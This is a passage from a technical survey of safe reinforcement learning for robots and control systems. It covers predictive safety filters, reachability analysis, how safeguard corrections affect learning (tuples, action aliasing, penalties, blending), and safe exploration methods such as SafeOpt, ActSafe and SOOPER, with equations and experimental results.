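$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert a_\pi - u_0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_i \in S_{\text{safe}},\quad s_N \in S_{\text{end}},$$

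where the model predicts the states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ that follow from the planned actions. The plan must also respect the limits on actions and stay where the model is reliable. The terminal set $S_{\text{end}}$ is a small region in which a simple controller is known to keep the system safe forever, such as a parked car with its brakes on. At each step, the filter works like this:

1. It searches for a plan of $N$ steps.
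2. If it finds one, it executes the first action and stores the rest as a backup.
3. If it finds none, it searches again over the steps that remain in the last valid plan. With a perfect model, the rest of that plan is always a solution.
4. If the plan runs out, the system is in the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

Once the filter has found a first plan, it therefore never depends on finding another. A short horizon makes the filter cautious, whereas it made the probabilistic shields unsafe. With 20 steps of a tenth of a second and a standstill as the terminal set, the car can plan a full stop only from speeds up to about 10 metres per second, so the filter would keep it below that speed even on an empty road. A longer horizon permits more actions but enlarges the optimization problem that the filter must solve at every step.

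A real system drifts away from its predicted path, so the filter tightens the constraints along the plan. The limits, scaled to 1, shrink to $1-\epsilon_i$ at step $i$, with

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets the size of the allowance for disturbances, and a smaller $\rho$ means feedback corrects deviations faster. With the paper's values of $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the tightening reaches 20% after ten steps and 38% after twenty.

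Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, for any given tightening, the system stays safe at a chosen probability level if the model error is small enough. The theorem doesn't specify how small the error must be. In their experiment, they chose the values by repeated simulation.

That experiment used a pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without passing 185 degrees, 5 degrees past upright. The terminal set was a region around the hanging position, so every plan had to include a safe way back down. The policy succeeded after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of motion, without breaking the limits, while the same learning policy broke them when run without the filter. The filter intervened less as the model improved.

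A small error in the model can still leave the filter without a plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a backup problem that permits constraint violations but penalizes them, so it always has a solution. Its solutions steer the system back toward states where the original filter works. The system approaches those states asymptotically, with no fixed deadline, and may violate constraints on the way.

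### Planning only where the model is reliable

Neural networks can model more complicated systems than the regression used for the pendulum, but a planner that searches many action sequences tends to find those for which the network's predictions are too optimistic. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier filters built on network ensembles did not account for this problem and often failed.

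Their filter, UPSi, confines plans to states and actions where the networks agree. For a single state variable, the test is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}} + \sigma^2_{\text{disagree}}} \ge \xi,$$

where the first variance is the randomness of the environment and the second is the disagreement between the networks. If the noise variance is 0.04 and the disagreement 0.01, the ratio is 0.8. If disagreement rises to 0.36, the ratio falls to 0.1 and a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the action. Because the measure is a ratio, it tolerates more disagreement in a noisier environment. A disagreement of 0.36 would pass the same threshold if the noise variance were 0.4.

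Within the reliable region, UPSi surrounds each planned state with an ellipsoid that contains every state the system might be in. The ellipsoid grows at each step to cover random disturbances and the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear. Every ellipsoid must stay entirely within the constraints, and the last must lie inside the terminal set.

The proof that these ellipsoids are large enough assumes that the networks' average predictions are unbiased in the reliable region and that the networks never underestimate the noise. The designer must also supply a safe controller to collect the first data. On standard benchmarks, UPSi made exploration substantially safer than earlier neural filters did, and its task performance was similar to that of the same learning method without a filter. However, Frauenknecht and colleagues tested a simplified version that the theorem does not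 cover.

### Computing what the system can reach

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the most thorough approach, computes the largest possible safe set. Let $m(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative in forbidden states. A program starts with $V = m$ and repeats

$$V(s) \leftarrow \min\left\{m(s),\ \max_a \min_w V(s')\right\},$$

where $w$ is the disturbance and $s'$ the next state. The final $V(s)$ is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible while the disturbance does its worst. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the largest controlled invariant set. Outside it, no controller could guarantee safety, so the filter can only choose the action with the highest $V$. For the car, $V$ would recover the stopping-distance rule without anyone having to think of it.

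This requires a complete model with known bounds on the disturbance, and the computation it takes grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and ten need $10^{20}$. The guarantee also depends on the grid's resolution, because the program has to interpolate between points.

Set-based reachability needs no grid because it follows a region of states forward in time. A move of 0.5 from 9.4 takes the robot to between 9.8 and 10, so the program allows it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the program then checks that the whole region lies in a known invariant set, or continues the prediction until the region lies in a safe terminal set. Describing an ellipsoid in ten dimensions takes about a hundred numbers, while the grid would need $10^{20}$ points.

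The method is conservative because the program must overestimate each region to be safe, and these overestimates build up. Over 20 steps without feedback, a disturbance of 0.1 per step makes the robot's position uncertain by 2 in each direction. Planning with feedback keeps the region smaller because the robot can correct its course.

Other people can also make it impossible to guarantee safety. A stationary car cannot prevent another from driving into it, so no action on a public road would pass a strict safety check. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often settle for passive or legal safety, which does not count unavoidable accidents that others cause.

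### Hard guarantees in ten dimensions

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) show how to enlarge a small safe set without computing a large one. An engineer certifies that a simple controller keeps the system within a small base set, such as the states close to steady hovering. A backup policy then learns to reach this set quickly without breaking a constraint. Its reward is $\beta^n$ for arriving safely in $n$ steps, with $\beta$ below 1, and zero if it fails.

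At each step, the program simulates the learned backup policy from the current state and calculates how the proposed action would change the simulated path. Barrier conditions along the path ensure that a safe return remains possible. These conditions are linear in the action, so finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic program. It always has a solution if the agent starts in a state where the backup policy works, because the backup policy's action satisfies every condition. The method doesn't require a proof that the backup policy is good, because a poor one makes the agent more cautious but not less safe.

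The harder test was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It had to follow a vertical loop whose top was at 3.5 metres while staying below a ceiling of 3 metres, so a safe agent could not track the loop perfectly. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run:

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Typical position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 |
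| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 |
| CBF-RL, filter kept | 100% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 |
| New method, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 |
| New method, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 |

Model predictive shielding switches to a backup controller when it can't confirm that a safe recovery would remain possible. With the learned backup, the quadrotor could recover from 84% of relevant states, up from 60%, and from 69.3% of those near the ceiling, up from 35.5%, so the agent could fly closer to the limit. CBF-RL tracked poorly, in part because its barrier could use only thrust, not rotation, to stay below the ceiling. The high penalty came close to perfect safety, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres, but its position error was nearly twice that of the best method.

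Yun and colleagues also ran a separate test on a wheeled robot with three state variables, where they could compare the learned safe set with the Hamilton-Jacobi solution. With a longer backup horizon, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest possible safe set, measured at one speed.

Each decision for the quadrotor took 0.62 milliseconds. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 but increased the decision time only to 0.82 milliseconds. The computation needed to find how the path depends on the current state grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Going from 10 to 20 variables would multiply this part of the work by eight, whereas the number of points in a grid with 100 points per variable would grow by a factor of $10^{20}$.

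The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the dynamics and that they include no random disturbance. Under that assumption, a move of 0.6 would be safe in a simulation of the robot near the drop, but a push of 0.1 would carry the robot over the edge.

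## How a safeguard changes what the agent learns

When a safeguard corrects an action, the environment responds to a different action from the one the policy proposed. The robot at position 9.4 proposes a move of 0.9, the projection reduces it to 0.5, and the environment returns a reward. The designer has to choose which of the two actions the learning algorithm credits with that reward. This choice can determine whether the agent learns to stay away from the edge or keeps proposing to drive over it.

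### Four ways to record a corrected step

Most of these algorithms train on records of single steps, each made up of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. Krasowski and colleagues call such a record a learning tuple and distinguish four ways to fill it in after a correction. If the robot meets no disturbance and earns a reward of 1, they look like this:

| Tuple | State | Action | Next state | Reward |
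|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9.4 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 1 |
| Adaption penalty | 9.4 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 1 minus a penalty |
| Safe action | 9.4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 1 |
| Both | The program stores the penalty tuple and the safe-action tuple | | | |

If the proposal was already safe, there is nothing to choose, because the proposed and executed actions are the same.

The naive tuple misrepresents the physics, since a real move of 0.9 would end at 10.3, but it accurately records what happens when the policy proposes 0.9 with the safeguard in place. Recovery RL uses it for this reason. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that if the task policy trained on the recovery policy's actions, it would never connect its own proposals with their results and might keep proposing the same unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead recommends crediting the executed action.

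Which advice is better depends largely on the learning algorithm. PPO is on-policy, so its update assumes that the recorded actions came from the current policy. Suppose the policy draws actions from a bell curve centred on 0.9, and the critic slightly overestimates the state's value, so every outcome falls a little short of the estimate. With naive tuples, this error does no lasting harm, because actions above 0.9 push the centre down, actions below it push the centre up, and the two effects cancel. With safe-action tuples, nearly every record contains 0.5, so the same error repeatedly pushes the centre away from 0.5 and further over the edge.

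SAC, TD3 and DQN can train on the safe-action tuple because they are off-policy. However, the critic then never trains on proposals that the safeguard rejects, and may badly overrate them. Applying the safeguard to the next action as well when computing the training target can reduce this error, much as masked Q-learning takes its maximum over allowed actions only. Off-policy algorithms can also use the naive tuple, as Recovery RL does. They then learn the value of each proposal given that the safeguard may replace it.

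A mask over a finite list of actions lets the agent choose only permitted actions, so the naive and safe-action tuples are identical. If a continuous mask rescales every action, the tuple should contain the policy's original output. Krasowski and colleagues warn that recording the rescaled action makes learning inconsistent.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested these choices on two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a quadrotor at a fixed point under random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. They trained TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions, using ten random seeds for each configuration. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

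For each task, all the safeguards used the same precomputed invariant set to decide which actions were safe, so differences between them come from the correction and the learning tuple. The main comparison was among replacement with a random safe action, projection, and masking by rescaling.

No agent with a safeguard violated a constraint. Agents without one did so during training on both tasks, even after their learning had levelled off. In tests of the trained quadrotor agents without a safeguard, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94% to 96%, while discrete PPO had no violations.

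The next table gives the average reward of the safeguarded quadrotor agents in 30 test episodes, followed by the intervention rate. Rewards are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Safeguard and tuple | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled replacement, naive | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% | −0.15, 5% |
| Sampled replacement, penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% | −0.15, 5% |
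| Sampled replacement, safe action | −0.43, 86% | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% | −0.15, 5% |
| Projection, naive | −0.31, 47% | −0.34, 46% | −0.25, 26% | −0.20, 52% |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33, 44% | −0.24, 2% | −0.22, 26% | −0.19, 49% |
| Projection, safe action | −0.44, 68% | −0.44, 74% | −0.21, 28% | −0.19, 49% |

The safe-action tuple worked very badly for PPO. With replacement, the safeguard overrode more than 80% of the agent's proposed actions by the end. The same tuple did not harm TD3 or SAC, which is consistent with PPO being on-policy and the other two off-policy. DQN's results varied little, with rewards between −0.05 and −0.09 under replacement and projection.

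Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward than projection or masking and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Masking gave mixed results. It earned −0.16 with TD3, better than any other safeguard with that algorithm, but −0.43 with continuous PPO. (Krasowski and colleagues also report an "intervention rate" for masking, but it compares the sizes of safe action sets, so it can't be set beside the percentages in the table.)

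The adaption penalty was only a constant subtracted from the reward at each intervention, but it gave the best average result for both replacement and projection. Most of the improvement was in PPO. For TD3 with replacement, the penalty made the average slightly worse, but by less than the variation between runs.

Krasowski and colleagues also report that penalized agents outperformed the average unprotected agent. That average is a weak comparison because three of the five unprotected agents were almost always in violation by the end. The unprotected discrete PPO agent earned −0.11, as much as the best protected version of the same algorithm.

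The pendulum task was too easy to show much difference between the methods. Nearly every combination earned between −0.06 and −0.15, with few or no interventions. The exceptions were again PPO agents with safe-action tuples. With projection, the continuous version earned −1.14 and the discrete version −0.52.

How the safeguard picks a replacement action also affects performance. With naive tuples, a failsafe controller did better than random sampling for continuous PPO (−0.27 against −0.39) but worse for discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2023 energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which the failsafe version outperformed sampling.

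Both tasks reward the agent for staying near the middle of the safe set. This probably favours random replacement, which often moves the agent inward. Projection should lose less in a task where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set. I would therefore not read this experiment as a general ranking, and Krasowski and colleagues ask for tests on harder problems. They also raise a practical problem with projection that is more likely to apply to other tasks. Small numerical errors can leave the optimization problem with no solution, so a projection filter needs a fallback.

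### Why distant proposals teach the agent nothing

At position 9.4, projection replaces a proposed move $a$ with $\min(a, 0.5)$, so proposals of 0.6 and 0.9 both become 0.5. How this action aliasing affects learning depends on where the designer places the safeguard.

Suppose the safeguard counts as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of proposals. Every proposal from 0.5 upwards then has the same value:

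$$Q(s,a) = Q(s,0.5) \quad\text{for } a \ge 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} = 0 \quad\text{for } a > 0.5.$$

TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of the critic:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network. If the best move is 0.1 and the policy proposes 0.9, the slope is zero and the update contains no hint that a smaller move would be better. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

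If the safeguard counts as part of the policy, the critic learns only about executed actions, and it may correctly rate 0.4 above 0.5. But the update is also multiplied by the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposal. This derivative is 1 for proposals below 0.5 and 0 for proposals above it, so the update for a proposal of 0.9 is again zero.

With several action components, the policy loses only part of the signal. Take a two-part action whose first part must not exceed 0.5. Projection turns (0.9, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.2), and the Jacobian, the table of how each executed part responds to each proposed part, is

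$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Jacobian has rank 1 instead of 2, which is why Markgraf and colleagues call it rank-deficient. The policy can still improve the second part of the action but gets no signal about the first. If both parts have a limit of 0.5, the safeguard moves a proposal of (0.9, 0.8) to the corner at (0.5, 0.5), and every entry of the Jacobian is zero. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with a navigation policy that gets stuck at such a corner.

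The zeros in the Jacobian are exact, but the critic is perfectly flat only if it is perfectly accurate. Because a neural network fits a smooth curve, the slope the critic learns among safe actions can extend some way past the safety limit and lead the policy back toward safe actions. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage when the safeguard is part of the policy.

### When the two treatments are the same

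The placement of the safeguard makes no difference for one group of algorithms, which includes A2C (advantage actor-critic), a simpler on-policy relative of PPO. A2C chooses actions at random and has a critic $V(s)$ that takes only the state as input. A2C scores an action by a weighted sum of the prediction errors $e_t$ that follow. These errors depend only on rewards and state values, so they are the same whether the program labels the step with 0.9 or 0.5. The update also needs the probability of an action under the policy. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad showed in 2020 that using the proposed action's probability gives a correct gradient on average, even when the projection belongs to the policy. Both treatments therefore produce identical updates from the same starting weights, as Markgraf and colleagues prove. The result also supports using proposed actions in on-policy learning.

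The proof doesn't extend to TD3, whose critic takes the action as an input. Markgraf and colleagues exclude PPO and SAC from their analysis because those algorithms modify the basic gradient.

Choosing actions at random reduces aliasing but doesn't remove it. If the policy samples from a normal distribution with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2, about 31% of its proposals fall below 0.5, and the agent can learn from them what smaller actions are worth. If the mean is 0.9, only about 2% fall below 0.5.

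### Penalties that restore the signal

The usual remedy when the safeguard is part of the environment is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$h = w\,\lVert a - a_{\text{exec}}\rVert^2.$$

A proposal of 0.6 now receives a penalty of $0.01w$, and a proposal of 0.9 receives a penalty of $0.16w$. The penalty contributes a slope of $-2w(a-0.5)$, or $-0.8w$ at 0.9, which moves the policy back toward the safe range. A constant penalty is the same for every proposal above 0.5, so it contributes no slope there, but it can still help an agent whose proposals fall on both sides of 0.5.

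A penalty in the reward cannot fix the Jacobian, so designers who put the safeguard in the policy can instead add the squared correction to the policy's training loss. This term pulls proposed actions to the edge of the safe set but no further, because it is zero there.

Markgraf and colleagues propose training a separate penalty critic, which predicts the discounted sum of future corrections for each proposed action. This critic can move the policy into the interior. Executing 0.5 takes the robot to about 9.9, where the safeguard will reject any move forward, and the critic can learn to predict those corrections.

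They compared all these versions on four tasks. Two were balancing tasks, again with a pendulum and a quadrotor. In the third, a point robot had to reach a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. In the fourth, the agent ran a building's battery and heat pump, trading electricity costs against indoor temperature. Each version had seven training runs. The table gives average test returns for TD3, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy:

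| Task | In environment, plain | In policy, plain | In environment, penalty | In policy, distance loss | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the safeguard worked better in the environment than in the policy on every task but the pendulum, where the difference was small. Several runs with the safeguard in the policy failed to converge. Remedies changed this ranking, and in statistical tests at least one improved policy version always matched or beat the penalized environment version. However, choosing the best weight after seeing the results makes every remedy look better than it is, and the variation between runs was often larger than the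 differences between remedies.

The simple distance loss did best in navigation, where the fastest safe route runs along the edge of the safe set. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks, where good performance and safety tend to coincide.

A2C gave identical results for the two plain treatments, as the theory predicts, but aliasing still hurt its performance considerably. On the pendulum, plain A2C had a return of −177, with about 170 interventions per episode. A penalty in the reward raised the return to −25, and the distance loss raised it to −7.

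Putting the safeguard in the policy slows training because the program has to differentiate through an optimization problem at every update. For TD3, training took about 3.6 times as long on the navigation task, 6 times as long on the pendulum and 12 times as long on the quadrotor and building tasks. A penalty in the reward added essentially no computing time. The penalty is the sensible first choice for most designers.

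Penalizing interventions can still lower the return. On the pendulum, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 2 lowered TD3's return from −13 to −45. In the building, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16 to −23, presumably because the agent gave up useful actions to avoid being corrected. In navigation, the same weight raised A2C's interventions from 57 to 100 per episode and lowered its return from −19 to −50.

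### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

Training in simulation without a safeguard and adding one at deployment would avoid these complications, but Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that the policy then meets corrections it has never had to account for, which often makes the combined system perform worse and less robustly. They studied several ways of including the filter in training, in simulation and on a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. One of their measures was chattering, the rapid jumping of control commands back and forth. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the drone experiments confirmed that penalties proportional to the correction often work better than constant penalties or none.

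*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. If the filter allows every action after which the agent can still stay safe, it never alters the best safe policy, so the agent can still learn that policy. In the paper's experiments, SAC performed as well with a filter as without one, and sometimes better. CPO earned substantially less reward on one of the tasks with the same amount of training.

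The filter also sped up learning by preventing unsafe exploration, though the speedup was smaller on one of the two tasks. These results are consistent with the aliasing problems, because the theorem shows only that a good policy exists behind the filter, and aliasing can still prevent a particular algorithm from finding it. The theorem does not cover filters that reject many harmless actions.

### Blending instead of switching

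Replacement by a fallback controller cuts the learning signal completely, because the executed action no longer depends on the proposal. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replace the switch with a gradual blend. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

$$a_{\text{exec}} = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,a_{\text{safe}},$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ comes from a controller that an engineer has certified in advance. The weight $\beta$ rises from 0 well inside the safe region to 1 at its boundary. With $\beta = 0.25$ and a retreat of −1 as the safe action, proposals of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.425 and 0.2. The two proposals now have different results, and three quarters of the slope reaches the policy. Blending also shrinks the exploration noise by the same factor, so the agent experiments less as danger approaches.

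The weight depends on a safety margin $m$, scaled to run from 1 in the interior to 0 at the boundary:

$$\beta = \frac{e^{p(1-m)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}.$$

The agent learns the sharpness $p$ along with its policy. Halfway to the boundary, $p = 2$ gives the safe controller a weight of 0.27, while $p = 8$ gives it 0.02. As a last resort, if the monitor detects an imminent violation, $\beta$ jumps to 1 and the safe controller takes over fully.

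Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a version that only switches, using five seeds on each of four simulated tasks. AutoSafe had no violations on any of them:

| Task | AutoSafe: return | Hard switching: return | Hard switching: violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 477.7 | 384.5 | 0 |
| Glucose control | −131.2 | −124.0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 740.8 | 17.5 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot | 2,015 | 1,881 | 0.2 |

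Most of the evidence for blending comes from the quadrotor. Hard switching did slightly better at glucose control, and the difference for the four-legged robot is small compared with the variation between runs. A barrier-function filter did badly on the two harder tasks, but it violated constraints on all four, so its results give little evidence of how projection performs when its guarantee is valid.

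A separate cart-pole experiment gives more direct evidence about learning. The safe controller always steered the cart to the centre of the track, while the target position was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. With hard switching and an off-centre target, the intervention rate fell at first but stalled after about 20,000 steps, just as the critic's errors rose sharply. With blending, the agent relied less and less on the safe controller at all three targets. In three training runs on a physical cart-pole, the weight on the safe controller also fell over time.

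### Is the policy safe without its safeguard?

These methods don't guarantee that the agent itself learns to act safely. Krasowski and colleagues state that safety holds only while the safeguard is between the agent and the environment. A policy trained on naive tuples may keep proposing unsafe actions, and in the CBF-RL experiments, agents trained with only a filter usually failed without it.

The intervention rate roughly indicates how much a policy depends on its safeguard. If a replacement or projection safeguard never intervenes during an episode, the episode would have gone the same way without it. The share of episodes without interventions is therefore a lower bound on the share that would be safe without the safeguard. The true share may be higher, because a cautious safeguard also corrects harmless actions.

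A low intervention rate per step can be misleading. If the safeguard intervenes independently on 2% of steps, it will intervene at least once in more than 98% of 200-step episodes. The test also covers only the conditions in which it was run.

By this measure, the policies in Markgraf and colleagues' experiments varied widely. The plain TD3 agent on the pendulum needed about one intervention per hundred episodes. On the quadrotor, with the safeguard in the environment, the agent needed 194 per episode, so the safeguard was controlling much of the flight. A penalty with a weight of 2 improved the return and reduced interventions to 46 per episode, which is still far too many to switch the safeguard off.

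Blending makes it harder to measure how much the agent depends on the safe controller. The controller contributes a little to almost every action, even in states where a switching safeguard would do nothing, so removing it changes the agent's behaviour almost everywhere. On the physical cart-pole, the weight given to the controller fell, which shows that the agent relied on it less, but Cao and colleagues' comparison does not test the learned policy without the controller.

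Penalties are the best-supported way to reduce an agent's dependence on its safeguard, and in CBF-RL they made the policy fairly safe without its filter. That may be good enough for a robot that can tolerate an occasional bump. If a single violation is unacceptable, the safeguard has to stay on after training, and the designer has to provide the computing power and sensors it needs.

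## Exploring outward from behaviour known to be safe

An agent that starts with one safe routine can use it to learn about slightly less cautious ones. These methods need a safe starting point and a model with uncertainty estimates. They allow only behaviour that would be safe under the most pessimistic prediction consistent with the data, and from this set they select the behaviour likely to be most informative. New data reduce the model's uncertainty, so the set of allowed behaviour grows.

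### How one measurement admits a new state

Suppose a rover must avoid slopes above a certain limit. Its safety margin at any spot is the limit minus the slope, in degrees. The designer models the margin with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every spot. Before any measurement, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 10$ everywhere, and the margins at two spots $x$ metres apart have a correlation of $e^{-x^2/2}$. The rover may enter a spot only if the lower confidence bound $\mu - 2\sigma$ is above zero.

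The rover measures a margin of 20 degrees where it stands, and later 16 degrees at a spot half a metre ahead:

| Measurements so far | Spot | Estimate | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 0 m | 0.5 m | 17.65 | 4.70 | 8.2 | Allowed |
| 20 at 0 m | 1 m | 12.13 | 7.95 | −3.8 | Refused |
| 20 at 0 m, 16 at 0.5 m | 1 m | 9.54 | 2.95 | 3.6 | Allowed |

The second measurement raised the estimated slope of the ground at 1 metre, but the rover may now go there because the uncertainty fell by more than the estimate rose.

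### From controller settings to states and dynamics

Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced this kind of search in 2015 with SafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning a system without ever trying a bad setting. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies it to the settings of a flight controller, where a setting is safe if its performance is above a threshold:

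1. The engineer supplies one setting that is known to work.
2. After each test flight, the program updates the Gaussian process and works out which settings are safe.
3. Among the safe settings, it finds those that might beat the current best and those whose results might certify new settings as safe.
4. It tests whichever of these has the most uncertain performance.

If the search never tried settings that might enlarge the safe set, it could stop at the best setting near the start and miss a better one farther away.

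SafeOpt's problem is simpler than reinforcement learning because its decisions cause no state transitions (*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, 2018), so a bad setting in one trial doesn't leave the quadrotor somewhere dangerous in the next. According to *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), the method also works only for policies with a few parameters. A controller with three gains has 1,000 settings to compare if each gain has ten candidate values, while the neural network policies in *ActSafe* have 750,000 parameters.

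In 2016, Turchetta and colleagues extended the idea to agents that move among a finite number of states. For these agents, a safe state is useful only if the agent can reach it through other safe states and get back.

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues applied the approach to continuous systems with partly unknown dynamics. They defined safety as stability, using a Lyapunov function, which falls as the system settles, much as energy does. The safe region contains the states from which every plausible model predicts that the function will fall, and it grows as the model improves. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method needs a manual reset at every time step and a grid over the states, which rules out most robots.

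### ActSafe: the worst model for cost, the most informative one for exploration

ActSafe applies the principle to whole policies. It starts from a set of policies known to stay within a cost budget $d$, and learns a model of the dynamics. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models consistent with the data so far. For each exploratory episode, the program solves

$$\max_\pi\ \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f'\in\mathcal{M}} J_C(\pi,f') \le d.$$

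The program evaluates the constraint under the model that gives the policy the highest cost, and the objective under the model in which the policy visits the most uncertain states and actions. It leaves reward out of the objective for a fixed number of episodes, then maximizes reward under the same pessimistic constraint.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode's policy has an expected cost within the budget. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a safe starting policy, and dynamics and costs that are smooth to a known degree. It also shows that the final policy is nearly the best that this expansion can reach. But the number of exploratory episodes in the theorem grows with the sixth power of the episode length. For the 1,000-step episodes in some of the experiments, that factor alone is $10^{18}$.

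The idealized version of ActSafe worked in small experiments. Over ten episodes with a simulated pendulum, it never exceeded the speed limit, while a variant that planned with the average model did. ActSafe ended with somewhat less reward than the variant.

For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used their disagreement as $\sigma$. The program adds $\lambda\lVert\sigma\rVert$, with $\lambda$ chosen by hand, to the cost of each step instead of searching for the worst model. The networks start untrained, so the agent first collects data for 200,000 steps during which safety does not count. This is 4% of training but amounts to 200 full episodes.

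After this warm-up, ActSafe had far lower safety costs than earlier methods on navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three tasks that gave reward only near the goal, it exceeded the budget once and clearly outperformed an agent that pursued reward from the start.

Restricting the agent can also make exploration faster. On a cart-pole task, ActSafe learned enough about the dynamics in a million steps, apparently because it had a smaller region to explore. An unrestricted explorer failed with a million steps but succeeded with 1.25 million.

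### A cautious policy to fall back on

ActSafe's first phase may earn almost no reward. SOOPER, the algorithm from Wendl and colleagues, works on the task from the first episode and relies on a cautious prior policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The prior policy may perform poorly, but it must stay within budget under every model plausible at the start.

A learned critic $Q_C$ estimates the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, with an extra charge for uncertainty. The task policy may act only while

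$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t Q_C(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The prior policy acts when the agent's estimated total cost, including a margin for uncertainty, exceeds the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 18. If the critic predicts a further cost of 6, plus 3 for uncertainty, the total is 27 and the prior policy takes over. In a later episode, better data may have reduced the uncertainty to 0.5. The total is then 24.5, so the task policy can continue.

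The task policy trains inside the learned model, where violations do no harm. Each simulated episode ends when the prior would take over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior's return from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can do better than the prior. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will relax the check.

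Under assumptions similar to ActSafe's, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the budget on expected cost. They also bound the total reward lost during learning. Apart from a term for the difficulty of learning the dynamics, this bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so with 100 times as many episodes, the bound on the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

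The simulated experiments covered five tasks, including walking and driving, with priors trained under different physics. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within budget on all five. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the budget. Costs were averaged over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the budget.

The researchers also trained a small race car that had to get past three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. Over five training runs, its return rose to about twice that of the prior policy while costs stayed within the limit.

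Much of this success depends on the prior. When Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, agents that learned their task policy from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback. A hand-written braking routine also kept the agent within budget, but the agent learned more slowly than with the trained prior. Without the simulated endings, the cart-pole and race car agents kept triggering the prior and their costs stayed high.

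### Testing each policy on a sample of models

Finding the worst plausible model is usually intractable, so ActSafe and SOOPER add a penalty for uncertainty instead. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a finite number of models and requires the policy to stay within a slightly reduced budget on every one. As data arrive, the method clips each model to the current confidence bounds.

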